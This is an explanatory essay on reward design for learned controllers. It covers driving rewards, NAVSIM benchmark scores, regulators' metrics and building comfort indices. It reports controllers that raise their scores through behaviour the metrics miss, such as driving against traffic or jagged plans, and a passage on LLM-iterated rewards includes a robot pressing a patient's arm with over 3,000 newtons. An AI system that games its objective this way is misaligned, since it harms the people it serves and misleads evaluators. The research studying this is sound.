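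This guarantee only preserves the ranking that the true reward produces, even if that ranking is bad, and doesn't ensure that a learning algorithm will find the best policy. Knox warns that people often overlook the method's assumptions. One is that the algorithm stores a separate value for each state, whereas modern driving controllers use neural networks. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed any such guarantee.

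### When a heavy penalty stops the car from moving

A designer might defend a lenient collision penalty as necessary for learning. At first, a controller may crash every 200 metres. In the earlier example, driving that badly loses points overall if the penalty is above 200. With a penalty of 500 million, the controller therefore quickly learns to stay parked. It then gets no more driving practice, so it never improves.

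Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but point out that the controller has correctly learned that it isn't yet safe enough to drive. They suggest starting from a controller that already drives reasonably well, or using temporary shaping. With shaping, the designer would set the true penalty at a level suitable for real roads, offset most of it at first, and reduce the offset as the car improves. In the example, the effective penalty could start below 200 points and rise as the distance between crashes increases. Once the offset is gone, the controller trains on the true reward.

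This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues leave the practical demonstration to future work. As crashes become rarer, the controller also has fewer of them to learn from. At 60 km/h, a car that crashes once every 500,000 km would drive for more than 8,000 simulated hours between crashes. Some algorithms can also undo the penalty by clipping rewards to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision becomes a penalty of 1 and only cancels out a reward of 1 for reaching the destination.

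### Tuning by trial and error

All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum as the reward, trained a controller, and changed the weights or terms until they liked how it drove. The final reward may then suit only the algorithm and training time used during tuning, which makes comparisons with other algorithms unfair. Knox and colleagues don't object to tuning a separate shaping term, or to changing the reward because a test run has shown the designer what it should measure.

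*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested these concerns in a small grid world. A simulated creature has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the creature can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward function has four values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

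The researchers trained the same algorithm on 5,196 such rewards, then changed its discount factor or learning rate and trained it again. They ranked the rewards by how well the creature did at the actual task. The rankings before and after the change were almost uncorrelated (0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical order). One reward led to a total score of about 232,000 with one learning algorithm and 107 with another.

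Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm. For 53 per cent of them, the policy that maximised the submitted reward failed at the task when food and water were in opposite corners. Twenty-two people tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the submitted one with at least one standard algorithm. Almost all 30 participants shaped their rewards, although the available algorithms could learn without shaping.

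The most common cause of error was rating how good each condition was without considering how the ratings would add up, which 83 per cent of the 30 participants did. One gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only, and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points at every step, even though each number seems sensible. The rewards for driving have a similar problem. The penalty of 100 for a crash applies only once, while the car collects 60 points for a good speed ten times a second, so the penalty is less severe than it may look.

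The study covered only one simple task, and its participants were students and a postdoctoral researcher, not engineers working on a product. Still, driving has many more attributes to get wrong, and the people who design reward functions for it have no exact measure of success to check them against.

Language models can now write rewards, train controllers on them and revise the rewards based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares several such methods on simulated robots. On a set of humanoid tasks, nine of 67 trained controllers scored at least 75 per cent on the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched the recordings and judged all nine unnatural, though two raters are very few. Scripted robots that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even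 though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automation speeds up the search for a reward, but the result still depends on the score used to choose between candidates.

### Driving rewards after the audit

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same problems in a later collection of driving papers. Most of the rewards added up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Many penalized every collision equally, whether the car scraped a post at low speed or hit a pedestrian at high speed. Nine publications had no comfort term, and none of the rewards adapted to the driving context.

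One criticism in the review is that an unweighted sum gives safety the same weight as progress. In practice, safety could get much less weight, because terms with larger values count for more in the sum. The review also describes a car blocked by an obstacle. If the reward penalizes waiting, the total penalty can eventually exceed the penalty for driving into the obstacle. The reward used by Cai and colleagues subtracts 1 point per second, so the waiting penalty would exceed a crash penalty of 2,342 points after about 39 minutes.

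Abouelazm and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for risky driving, such as one based on time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. The penalty would help a controller learn before it crashes, but it counts as shaping under the audit's standards because a short time-to-collision is a warning of harm, not harm itself. Designers could follow the advice of both the review and the audit by keeping the risk term separate and gradually removing it. The review also proposes ranked rules as an alternative to a weighted sum.

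Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating a reward other than the eight checks, which they consider impractical to apply by hand to something as complex as driving. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) automates part of the work with a metric for how closely the preferences implied by a reward match a person's own preferences between sets of possible trips. The metric extends the check on preference order from a single pair of trips to an overall measure of agreement. The paper cautions that the metric can mislead a designer if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

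### What regulators count

Regulators judge cars by their performance on the road, often measured as distance driven per undesirable event. When Knox and colleagues wrote their paper, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies that test self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Companies also had to report each collision, and analysts sometimes used these reports to calculate miles per collision.

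A safety driver's caution can move miles per disengagement and miles per collision in opposite directions. Suppose a car drives 100,000 miles and gets into 50 worrying situations, five of which would end in a collision if nobody intervened. A cautious safety driver takes over all 50 times, which gives 2,000 miles per disengagement and no collisions. With the same software, a more relaxed driver takes over 20 times and prevents three of the five collisions. The result is 5,000 miles per disengagement, which looks better, but the car has a collision every 50,000 miles.

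A company could improve its disengagement figure by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, or by testing on easier roads. Comparing disengagements with collisions helps detect the first tactic but not the second, because neither measure accounts for how difficult the driving was. A collision count also gives a scratch and a death the same weight. Miles per fatality avoids that, but deaths are so rare that a test fleet would have to drive a very long distance to produce a useful figure. Each of these measures covers only distance travelled and one kind of failure, two of the eight attributes that Knox and colleagues list for driving.

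California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, which the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee, calls them the most significant update since the DMV first permitted driverless testing in 2018. Companies must now report system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions, according to the trade article *California sets rules for driverless trucking* in CCJ.

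Immobilizations are a useful addition because a car that freezes in the middle of a street causes inconvenience and sometimes danger without hitting anything. Hard braking is more ambiguous because a hard stop can prevent a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues note that penalizing hard braking in a reward can conflict with safety. A company that trained its cars to avoid it could make them brake too gently in an emergency.

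Since 1 July 2026, police in California have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see an alleged traffic violation by a self-driving vehicle, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Knox and colleagues found obedience to the law hard to express as a number because the penalties for breaking it range from fines to lost time and imprisonment. Notices are easier to count, but the total depends on where police are present.

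Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that the rules also require at least 50,000 miles (about 80,000 km) of testing in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 miles for heavy ones. If crashes occur at random, a car that averages one per 500,000 km has an 85 per cent chance of completing the light-vehicle minimum without one. A car that crashes five times as often still has a 45 per cent chance, so a crash-free record over that distance is weak evidence of which car is safer.

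## Driving benchmarks: what happens when planners are trained on the score

Researchers compare planners, the programs that output a self-driving car's path, by scoring them on the same benchmark scenes. Designers intended these scores for judging finished planners, but many research groups now also use them as rewards in training. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic, training on the score usually raises it. Whether the driving also improves depends on what the score leaves out and how the simulated car follows the planned path.

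### From copying a driver to simulating a drive

Older benchmarks measured how far a planner's path was from the human driver's recorded path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the field moved away from this measure, which provides little evidence of safe driving. It penalizes a safe path that differs from the human's, and it can favour a planner that has no view of the road. *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network that received only the car's own motion, without camera images, and still matched the best results on a popular dataset. About 75 per cent of the scenes in that dataset were simple straight driving.

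Comparing a planner's path with a recording is an open-loop test, because the planner's choices never change what it sees next. In a closed-loop test, its choices affect what it sees, as on a real road, but closed-loop simulators are slow and their images often look artificial. NAVSIM is a compromise in which the planner receives real camera images and gives one path for the next four seconds. A simulated car then follows that path while every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements, whatever the simulated car does.

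### The PDM Score

NAVSIM combines five subscores, each between 0 and 1, into the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDM Score:

PDM Score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene could safely cover.
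- TTC (time-to-collision) is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision at any moment and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, jerk and turning all stay within fixed limits, and 0 otherwise.

If a car makes 80 per cent of the possible progress and gets full marks on everything else, it scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 11/12, or 0.917. If it leaves the road, it scores 0, however well it did on the other terms.

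Unlike most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested, this formula never scores a crash with another road user above staying parked. A car that stands still when it could have moved gets no marks for progress but keeps the other seven twelfths of the score, or 0.583. The formula is still very tolerant of risk. A planner that gets full marks in every scene where it doesn't crash averages more than the stationary car as long as it crashes in fewer than five of every 12 scenes, each of which lasts only four seconds.

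The weights come from an earlier competition, and Dauner and colleagues report that equal weights would not have changed the top three places in their own 2024 competition. Human drivers score 94.8 out of 100 on the test scenes. They lose almost all of the other points on progress, because they cover less distance in four seconds than the rule-based planner could, so a planner can't reach the maximum by imitating them. By January 2026, the best version of a planner called DrivoR scored 94.6, according to *Driving on Registers* (2026).

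### The extended score

Dauner and colleagues acknowledged that the score ignored traffic lights and that a high score did not guarantee good closed-loop driving. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a second version of the benchmark and an extended score, EPDMS. EPDMS multiplies the result by two more terms, for driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights. It also adds lane keeping and extended comfort to the weighted average, each with a weight of 2. Extended comfort checks whether successive plans lead to similar motion (*DriveVLA-M0*, 2026). The original comfort term now also covers the car's motion just before the plan begins.

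The weights now add up to 16, so the car with 80 per cent progress and full marks elsewhere scores 15/16, or 0.938. If the human driver in the recording broke a rule, EPDMS doesn't penalize the planner for breaking the same rule. This prevents a penalty for briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, but Cao and colleagues warn that it could also hide real failures.

The full test has two stages. The first scores the planner's path over four seconds. The second gives the planner artificial camera images from several positions near where the human driver ended up, some slightly off course, and scores a new plan from each, with the most weight on positions closest to where the planner's own path ended. The final score is the first stage's score multiplied by the weighted average from the second, so a planner needs to recover from small errors as well as drive well from a good position.

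Across 83 planners, a straight-line fit based on this two-stage test explained about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70 per cent for a single stage. The comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because the closed-loop simulator couldn't score them. It is therefore stronger evidence for the second stage than for these three of the four new terms.

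### Using the score as a reward

The PDM Score is named after a planner that used the same formula to choose between possible paths, so the formula was an objective before it was a benchmark. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM competition learned to predict the subscores of many candidate paths and used the predictions to choose one. *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) uses the score as the planning reward in the first phase of training, then replaces it in the second phase with a reward for the path's endpoint and for safety. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) trains a planner on the components of EPDMS without any human driving to imitate.

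There is a good case for training planners on the benchmark score. *HAD* (2026) compares rewards for the same planner and finds that rewarding it for staying near the recorded path led to an EPDMS of 62.6, while rewarding it with the PDM Score led to 87.8. Lane keeping rose from 85.1 to 94.7 and extended comfort from 3.9 to 84.5, although the PDM Score includes neither. Giving the planner a separate reward for each metric raised EPDMS to 88.6. These results don't show whether training on the PDM Score improves a planner that already imitates people well.

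Zhu, Qu and colleagues tested that in *When the Score Becomes the Target* (September 2026). They took planners that other groups had released in two versions, one from before training on a score and one from after, and compared how the two versions drove.

Zhu and colleagues divide scoring into four steps:

S = G(h(m(T(u))))

Here u is the planned path. Execution, T, turns it into the motion of the simulated car. Measurement, m, records quantities such as acceleration. Subscore mapping, h, converts each measurement into a number between 0 and 1, and aggregation, G, combines those numbers. If D is a measured behaviour and c = h(D) is its subscore, the effect of a small change in D on the score is:

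∂S/∂D = (∂G/∂c) × h′(D)

If either factor is zero, the planner can change that behaviour without affecting its score. The first factor is zero when the formula leaves the behaviour out, and the second is zero when the subscore is flat. A change in the plan can also disappear during execution, before scoring.

### Omission: driving on the wrong side

The first version of NAVSIM has a subscore for driving direction but gives it a weight of zero. To test the consequences, Zhu and colleagues took paths that followed the route correctly and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 metres without changing the speed. They kept 42 pairs of original and shifted paths in which both avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made nearly equal progress, and scored the same on time-to-collision and comfort.

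The shifted paths went an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet the average PDM Score differed by only 0.000019. If driving direction had been a multiplier in the score, as it is in EPDMS, the difference would have been 0.797.

The paths in this test were artificial, but some real planners also got worse at driving in the correct direction while their scores improved. TOAD, for example, leaves the trained planner unchanged and searches for a higher-scoring path each time the planner runs. After one round of search, the path with the highest predicted score had gained 0.008 in actual PDM Score, but its direction subscore had fallen from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD doesn't normally use that path directly, because it also penalizes discomfort and straying from the original plan. Direction compliance rose slightly with a later version of TOAD whose objective included direction, but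 that version also differed in other ways.

The WOD-E2E driving benchmark has a similar gap. According to *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its score checks a path only at three and five seconds, so a planner trained on it could drift in between. The paper adds checks at one, two and four seconds for training, but keeps the original score for evaluation.

### Thresholds: a comfort term that almost nobody fails

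Comfort makes up a sixth of the weighted average, but Zhu and colleagues found that planners failed it in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations, or 0.14 per cent. The limits allow acceleration of up to 2.40 m/s² and braking of up to 4.05 m/s², so accelerating at 2.3 m/s² scores the same as accelerating at 0.3 m/s². One of the six comfort checks can never fail, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always recorded as zero.

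Dauner and colleagues noticed that almost every planner got full marks for comfort, and concluded that planners naturally learn to drive smoothly by imitating people. Another explanation is that the comfort limits are loose, since planners trained on rewards also pass nearly every time.

Most subscores have only two or three possible values, so many different paths get the same total. For each scene, the planner DiffusionDrive v2 chooses from 800 candidate paths. In 274 of 450 scenes, more than one path tied for the highest PDM Score, and these ties averaged about 147 paths. Some of the tied paths were fairly straight, while others swerved repeatedly.

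Results from a second driving simulator, nuPlan, show how such a threshold can hide a change in closed-loop driving. Reward training raised the closed-loop score of a planner called Plan-R1 from 0.855 to 0.889. The planner's highest forward or backward jerk, averaged over the scenes, rose by 18 per cent, but its comfort subscore barely changed, from 0.999 to 0.997. Other measures improved, including progress and the consistency of successive plans, so the rougher motion may have been worth accepting, but the score doesn't show that there was a trade-off.

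Scoring comfort on a finer scale helps only partly. Zhu and colleagues replaced the pass mark with three continuous scores, and DiffusionDrive v2 stayed ahead of its predecessor with all of them. Even the strictest preserved 65 per cent of the newer planner's lead on one set of scenes and 75 per cent on another. All three scores measured the car's motion after the simulator had smoothed it.

### Execution: jagged plans and smooth cars

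A planner for NAVSIM outputs positions, often half a second apart, and a tracking controller steers the simulated car along them. The controller can't make the car jump from side to side, so it turns a jagged plan into fairly smooth motion, which NAVSIM then scores.

Zhu and colleagues smoothed the positions planned by DiffusionDrive v2. This removed 70 to 74 per cent of its heading jitter, a measure of how much the path changes its rate of turning, but changed the average PDM Score by less than 0.01. They also smoothed the speeds planned by another planner, Qwen-Drive, without changing its route. The fastest change in speed fell from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², and the score fell by 0.0002.

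This could be a strength of the system. Passengers feel the car's motion and never see the plan, so a good tracking controller can make a jagged plan harmless. Zhu and colleagues agree that this is not in itself a fault in the benchmark. It becomes a problem if someone uses the same planner with a different controller.

### Planners before and after reward training

The table shows five planners on NAVSIM's standard test, first trained by imitation and then with a reward. Higher is better for the lane keeping and direction subscores, while lower is better for heading jitter (in radians) and the largest gap between the plan and the car (in metres).

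| Planner | PDM Score | Lane keeping | Direction | Heading jitter | Gap between plan and car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.575 → 0.893 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 | 0.583 → 0.982 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.609 → 0.564 |
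| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 | 0.584 → 1.240 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 | 0.743 → 0.745 |

ReCogDrive-2B gained 0.042 in PDM Score, but its lane keeping worsened and its heading jitter more than tripled. Some of the gain reflects better driving. In the first stage of the harder two-stage test, it stayed on the road in 91 per cent of scenes, up from 83 per cent. When Zhu and colleagues rescored its original paths with EPDMS, which includes lane keeping and direction, the total still rose by 0.019.

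The decline in lane keeping is also hard to interpret. Outside junctions, the subscore is 0 if the car is more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for about two seconds. Knox and colleagues would count that as reward shaping, not as an outcome. The fall in direction compliance is smaller but more clearly a loss.

NoRD was trained on the same PDM Score as ReCogDrive, but it improved on almost every measure. Its lane keeping, direction and heading jitter all got better, and the gap between plan and car stayed about the same. The share of scenes in which it neither scored zero for collisions nor left the road rose from 81.7 to 92.3 per cent. In those scenes it made the same progress as before, and overall it planned slightly slower and shorter drives. Its progress subscore therefore rose because it failed less often.

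One possible reason is that NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving, so training can't teach it a jagged path that no person would drive. But NoRD also started from a much lower score. Even after reward training, it scored lower than ReCogDrive-2B did with imitation alone, so it may have had more ordinary mistakes left to correct. Zhu and colleagues did not test a version of NoRD without the fixed set, so they can't separate these explanations.

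The two-stage test, in which planners make new plans from artificial images, shows a similar contrast. DiffusionDrive could not be tested because it needs laser measurements and the test provides only camera images. NoRD's combined EPDMS rose from 0.178 to 0.257. The scores of Qwen-Drive and both versions of ReCogDrive changed by less than 0.01, too little to distinguish from no change. The extended comfort of those three fell sharply, for example from 0.76 to 0.33 for ReCogDrive-2B in the first stage, while NoRD's rose from 0.60 to 0.65.

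### A closed-loop gain that became a loss

Zhu and colleagues then let the planners make a new plan every half second, for four seconds, in WorldEngine, a closed-loop simulator. They compared two ways of executing each plan. With tracking, a controller steers a simple model of a car, as in NAVSIM. With playback, the method released with the simulator, the car moves directly to the plan's position for half a second later and takes on the speed the plan implies there. Everything else, including the first plan, was the same.

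The table gives the average PDM Score over these closed-loop runs. For TOAD, "before" means without search and "after" means with it.

| Planner | Tracking, before | Tracking, after | Playback, before | Playback, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 | 0.798 | 0.688 | 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 | 0.786 | 0.690 | 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 | 0.834 | 0.787 | 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 | 0.648 | 0.516 | 0.672 |
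| TOAD | 0.843 | 0.916 | 0.761 | 0.854 |

ReCogDrive-2B gained 0.218 with tracking but lost 0.236 with playback. ReCogDrive-8B and Qwen-Drive also gained with tracking and lost with playback. NoRD improved with both, by 0.186 with tracking and 0.156 with playback.

Qwen-Drive's planned speeds help explain its reversal. Suppose a plan sets the car's speed at 7 m/s after half a second and 6 m/s after a full second. Playback moves the car to the half-second point at 7 m/s, and the planner makes a new plan. If the new plan sets the speed at 9 m/s half a second later, the car speeds up by 2 m/s instead of slowing by 1 m/s, so the planned speed for that moment has risen by 3 m/s.

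In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 per cent of the reward-trained planner's plans included a slowdown between the half-second and one-second marks. Yet in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan raised the speed that the previous one had set for the same moment. The imitation-trained planner did this in one scene. In one of the reward-trained planner's scenes, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s and left the road. In the main comparison, the controller used for tracking reduced the average increase to 0.58 m/s, compared with 2.17 m/s in playback.

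Executing a single plan without replanning gave almost the same score with both methods, which suggests that the feedback from one plan to the next mattered more than how the car executed any one plan. Zhu and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause, and they don't show that training favoured jagged plans because the tracking controller would smooth them out. That explanation doesn't fit well with the results for Qwen-Drive, whose plans became easier for the controller to follow after reward training.

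The result is also weak evidence about which planner would drive better on a real road. Playback lets the car move in ways a real car might not be able to, so the losses may overstate the danger. The scenes last four seconds, and the WorldEngine developers selected them because another planner had failed in similar situations. In the main comparison, other vehicles followed their recorded paths, although the earlier playback runs gave similar losses when traffic reacted to the car. Zhu and colleagues tested released planners without retraining them, so the results don't show how much would change with another training run.

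### A rank correlation of 0.90

There is also evidence that the PDM Score predicts closed-loop driving fairly well. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) compared published results on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes and simulated traffic that reacts to the car. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. Eight planners had complete results on both benchmarks.

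| Planner | PDM Score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree. If d is the difference between a planner's two ranks, the squared differences add up to 8, and with n = 8 planners the correlation is:

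ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 48/504 ≈ 0.90

Only three of the 28 pairs are in a different order. By comparison, distance from the human's path did not correlate significantly with the driving score in a set of seven planners.

SafeDrive accounts for two of the three inversions. It is third by PDM Score but fifth by driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overcautious driving, but there is little evidence for that in their own figures. SafeDrive scored higher for progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which ranked above it on Bench2Drive, and the version of the driving score in this table leaves out penalties for driving too slowly. Chance may explain some of the differences, since the same planner's driving score can vary by about five points between runs.

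The high correlation makes the PDM Score useful for choosing among planners like these, but it doesn't show that training a planner on the score will improve its driving. Published planners differ in how well they detect other cars, predict traffic and follow the road, and better skills tend to raise both scores. Training on a score can improve those skills, but it can also raise the score through behaviour that hardly varied among the planners in the comparison.

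For example, if all eight planners normally drive on the correct side of the road, leaving direction out of the score barely affects their ranking. The correlation stays high, but the score doesn't penalize a planner trained on it for driving on the wrong side. Comfort has a similar problem in practice. All eight planners scored at least 99.9 out of 100 for it, so their results can't show whether the comfort term would detect an uncomfortable planner. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying only the subscores for collisions, staying on the road and progress gave the same correlation of 0.90. The other two subscores, which have seven twelfths of the weight in the average, didn't improve the correlation.

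Some planners in the sample had already used the score in training. Hydra-MDP, for instance, learned to predict the subscores. But each planner appears only once, so the comparison doesn't show what that training changed. Wang and colleagues caution that the relationship could be stronger or weaker within a single design than across designs. The same limit applies to Cao and colleagues' comparison of 83 planners.

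To test whether a score works as a training target, researchers need to compare the same planner before and after training on it, using measures that the score doesn't include. The pairs that Zhu and colleagues tested provide some of this evidence. Reward training raised ReCogDrive-2B's PDM Score by 4.2 points, but whether its closed-loop score rose or fell depended on how the simulator executed its plans. Comparing different planners might suggest that such a gain would make a planner drive much better, since in Wang and colleagues' sample SparseDriveV2 is 3.4 points above Hydra-NeXt on the PDM Score and 15 points above it on the driving score.

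## Heating and cooling: comfort indices and energy ratios

Driving benchmarks score comfort as a pass or a fail, and many learning controllers for buildings treat temperature similarly. Their reward combines energy use with a penalty for leaving a temperature band, so every temperature inside the band counts as equally comfortable. In data centres, where the cooling serves computers, operators judge efficiency by a ratio that can improve while total energy use rises.

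### The price of a degree

A typical reward for each time step is:

r = −E − w × V

E is the energy used, V is how many degrees the room is outside the temperature band, and the weight w determines how much energy a degree is worth. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses a band of 20 to 26 °C, so V is 2 at 18 °C and 0 anywhere in the band.

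If the discomfort weight w is too low, the highest-scoring controller leaves the heating off. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating, and tested 12 weights between 0.02 and 2. At the low end, not heating scored best, although the house averaged about 7 degrees outside the comfort band over a two-week test. E is 1 when the heat pump uses 0.5 kWh of electricity per square metre per day. Keeping the house almost entirely within the band took about 0.15 kWh per square metre per day, a penalty of 0.31 points per step. The penalty for leaving it cold is about 7.1w points, so not heating scores higher whenever w is below about 0.04.

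Above that level, a little extra energy at first improves comfort a lot. When Liebeskind and colleagues raised the weight from 0.375 to 2, their learned controllers used 5 to 9 per cent more energy and reduced violations of the band by a factor of about seven. At a weight of 100, one of them used 47 per cent more energy than at 2 for a much smaller improvement. A controller that planned ahead with a model of the house kept almost as close to the band with 26 per cent less energy. It also had better information, but the gap suggests that much of the extra energy was due to poor learning rather than needed for comfort.

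The right weight depends on the building, the climate and the units, so designers can't simply copy one from another project. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures, with weights chosen by trial. The default reward in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and gives energy and carbon emissions 0.4 each. Each term has a maximum size of 1, so the worst possible discomfort lowers the reward by 0.2. Heating that needs more than a quarter of the maximum energy and emissions lowers it by more than that. A controller trained with these weights still had no comfort violations in simulation, perhaps because the building rarely needed so much heat.

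### What the band leaves out

If the weight on comfort is high enough to keep the room inside the comfort band, an ideal controller holds it at 20 °C in winter, because heating it to 23 °C would use more energy without improving the comfort score. In summer, the same controller lets the room reach 26 °C. Conventional controllers can also keep a room's temperature close to a limit. The one that Liebeskind and colleagues used for comparison aims for 0.2 degrees above the lower limit.

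A reward based on keeping indoor temperature within a band omits other things that affect comfort. At 20 °C, someone in a jumper who is moving boxes may be warm, while someone in a thin shirt beside a cold window may not be. At 26 °C, a breeze helps and humidity makes people less comfortable. The band also ignores air quality. Outdoor air needs heating in winter, so a controller that can reduce ventilation saves energy by doing so and loses no points unless a separate rule requires enough fresh air.

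Missing sensors are one reason for these gaps. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* does not use a fuller comfort index because its test system had no sensors for the extra inputs that index needs.

Some rewards, including the one in *Quantifying the Energy Floor*, also count discomfort only when a building is occupied. This makes sense for an empty office at night, but if the controller takes occupancy from a timetable, the discomfort of someone who works late isn't counted.

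### Fanger's predicted mean vote

The Danish engineer Ole Fanger developed an index that covers most of the missing factors. The predicted mean vote, or PMV, estimates how a group of people would rate a room on a seven-point scale: cold (−3), cool (−2), slightly cool (−1), neutral (0), slightly warm (1), warm (2) and hot (3). It has six inputs:

- air temperature
- radiant temperature, which reflects the heat from walls, windows and other surfaces
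- humidity
- air speed
- the heat people's bodies produce, which depends on their activity
- the insulation of their clothing

With enough sensors, a building's operators can measure air temperature, radiant temperature, air speed and humidity, but they usually have to assume the occupants' metabolic rate and clothing insulation. *Investigating current trends in clothing insulation* (Rupp, Kazanci and Toftum, 2021) describes clothing as one of the most difficult inputs to estimate in field studies.

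A second formula converts the average vote into the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people, or PPD. It counts people as dissatisfied if they would vote 2 or more in either direction:

PPD = 100 − 95 × exp(−0.03353·PMV⁴ − 0.2179·PMV²)

At a PMV of 0, PPD is 5 per cent. This is the lowest value the formula can give, so even the best setting leaves one person in 20 dissatisfied. PPD rises to about 10 per cent at a PMV of 0.5 and to 26 per cent at a PMV of 1.

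Some designers use this percentage in the reward, as *ADAPT* (2026) does. A neutral room then scores better than a slightly cool one, which isn't the case within a band. The difference is small near neutral, where the curve is almost flat. Moving from 0 to 0.5 adds about 5 percentage points, while moving from 0.5 to 1 adds about 16. A controller that also has to save energy will therefore settle slightly to the side of neutral that uses less energy.

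The extra inputs also give a controller more ways to save energy. In *HVAC control based on reinforcement learning and fuzzy reasoning* (2024), a controller learned to reach the same PMV with less cooling by increasing the air speed. It saved 6.16 per cent more on energy costs than learned controllers that adjusted only the temperature of the supplied air. This is a good solution if the index accurately reflects how moving air feels to people. If the index overestimates how much a breeze helps, the controller will rely too much on air speed, and the energy savings will look just as good.

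### Comparing the index with people's votes

*Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared PMV predictions with 56,771 votes from the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II. ASHRAE is an American society of heating and cooling engineers, and its database combines more than 50 field studies worldwide. PMV predicted the right category for 34 per cent of the votes. Its average error was about one point on the seven-point scale, and it explained only 8 per cent of the variation in votes.

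About 41 per cent of people in the database voted neutral, so guessing "neutral" every time would have been right more often than the predicted mean vote (PMV). A simple model that Cheung and colleagues built from air temperature alone was also more accurate than PMV on this database. When PMV predicted that people would feel cold, it was right for only 7 per cent of them.

Defenders of the index can reply that Fanger designed it to predict the average vote of a group, not each person's vote. Cheung and colleagues tested this by averaging the votes of people with similar predictions. If PMV were right, the average vote would equal PMV. Instead, they found:

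average vote = 0.41 × PMV + 0.16

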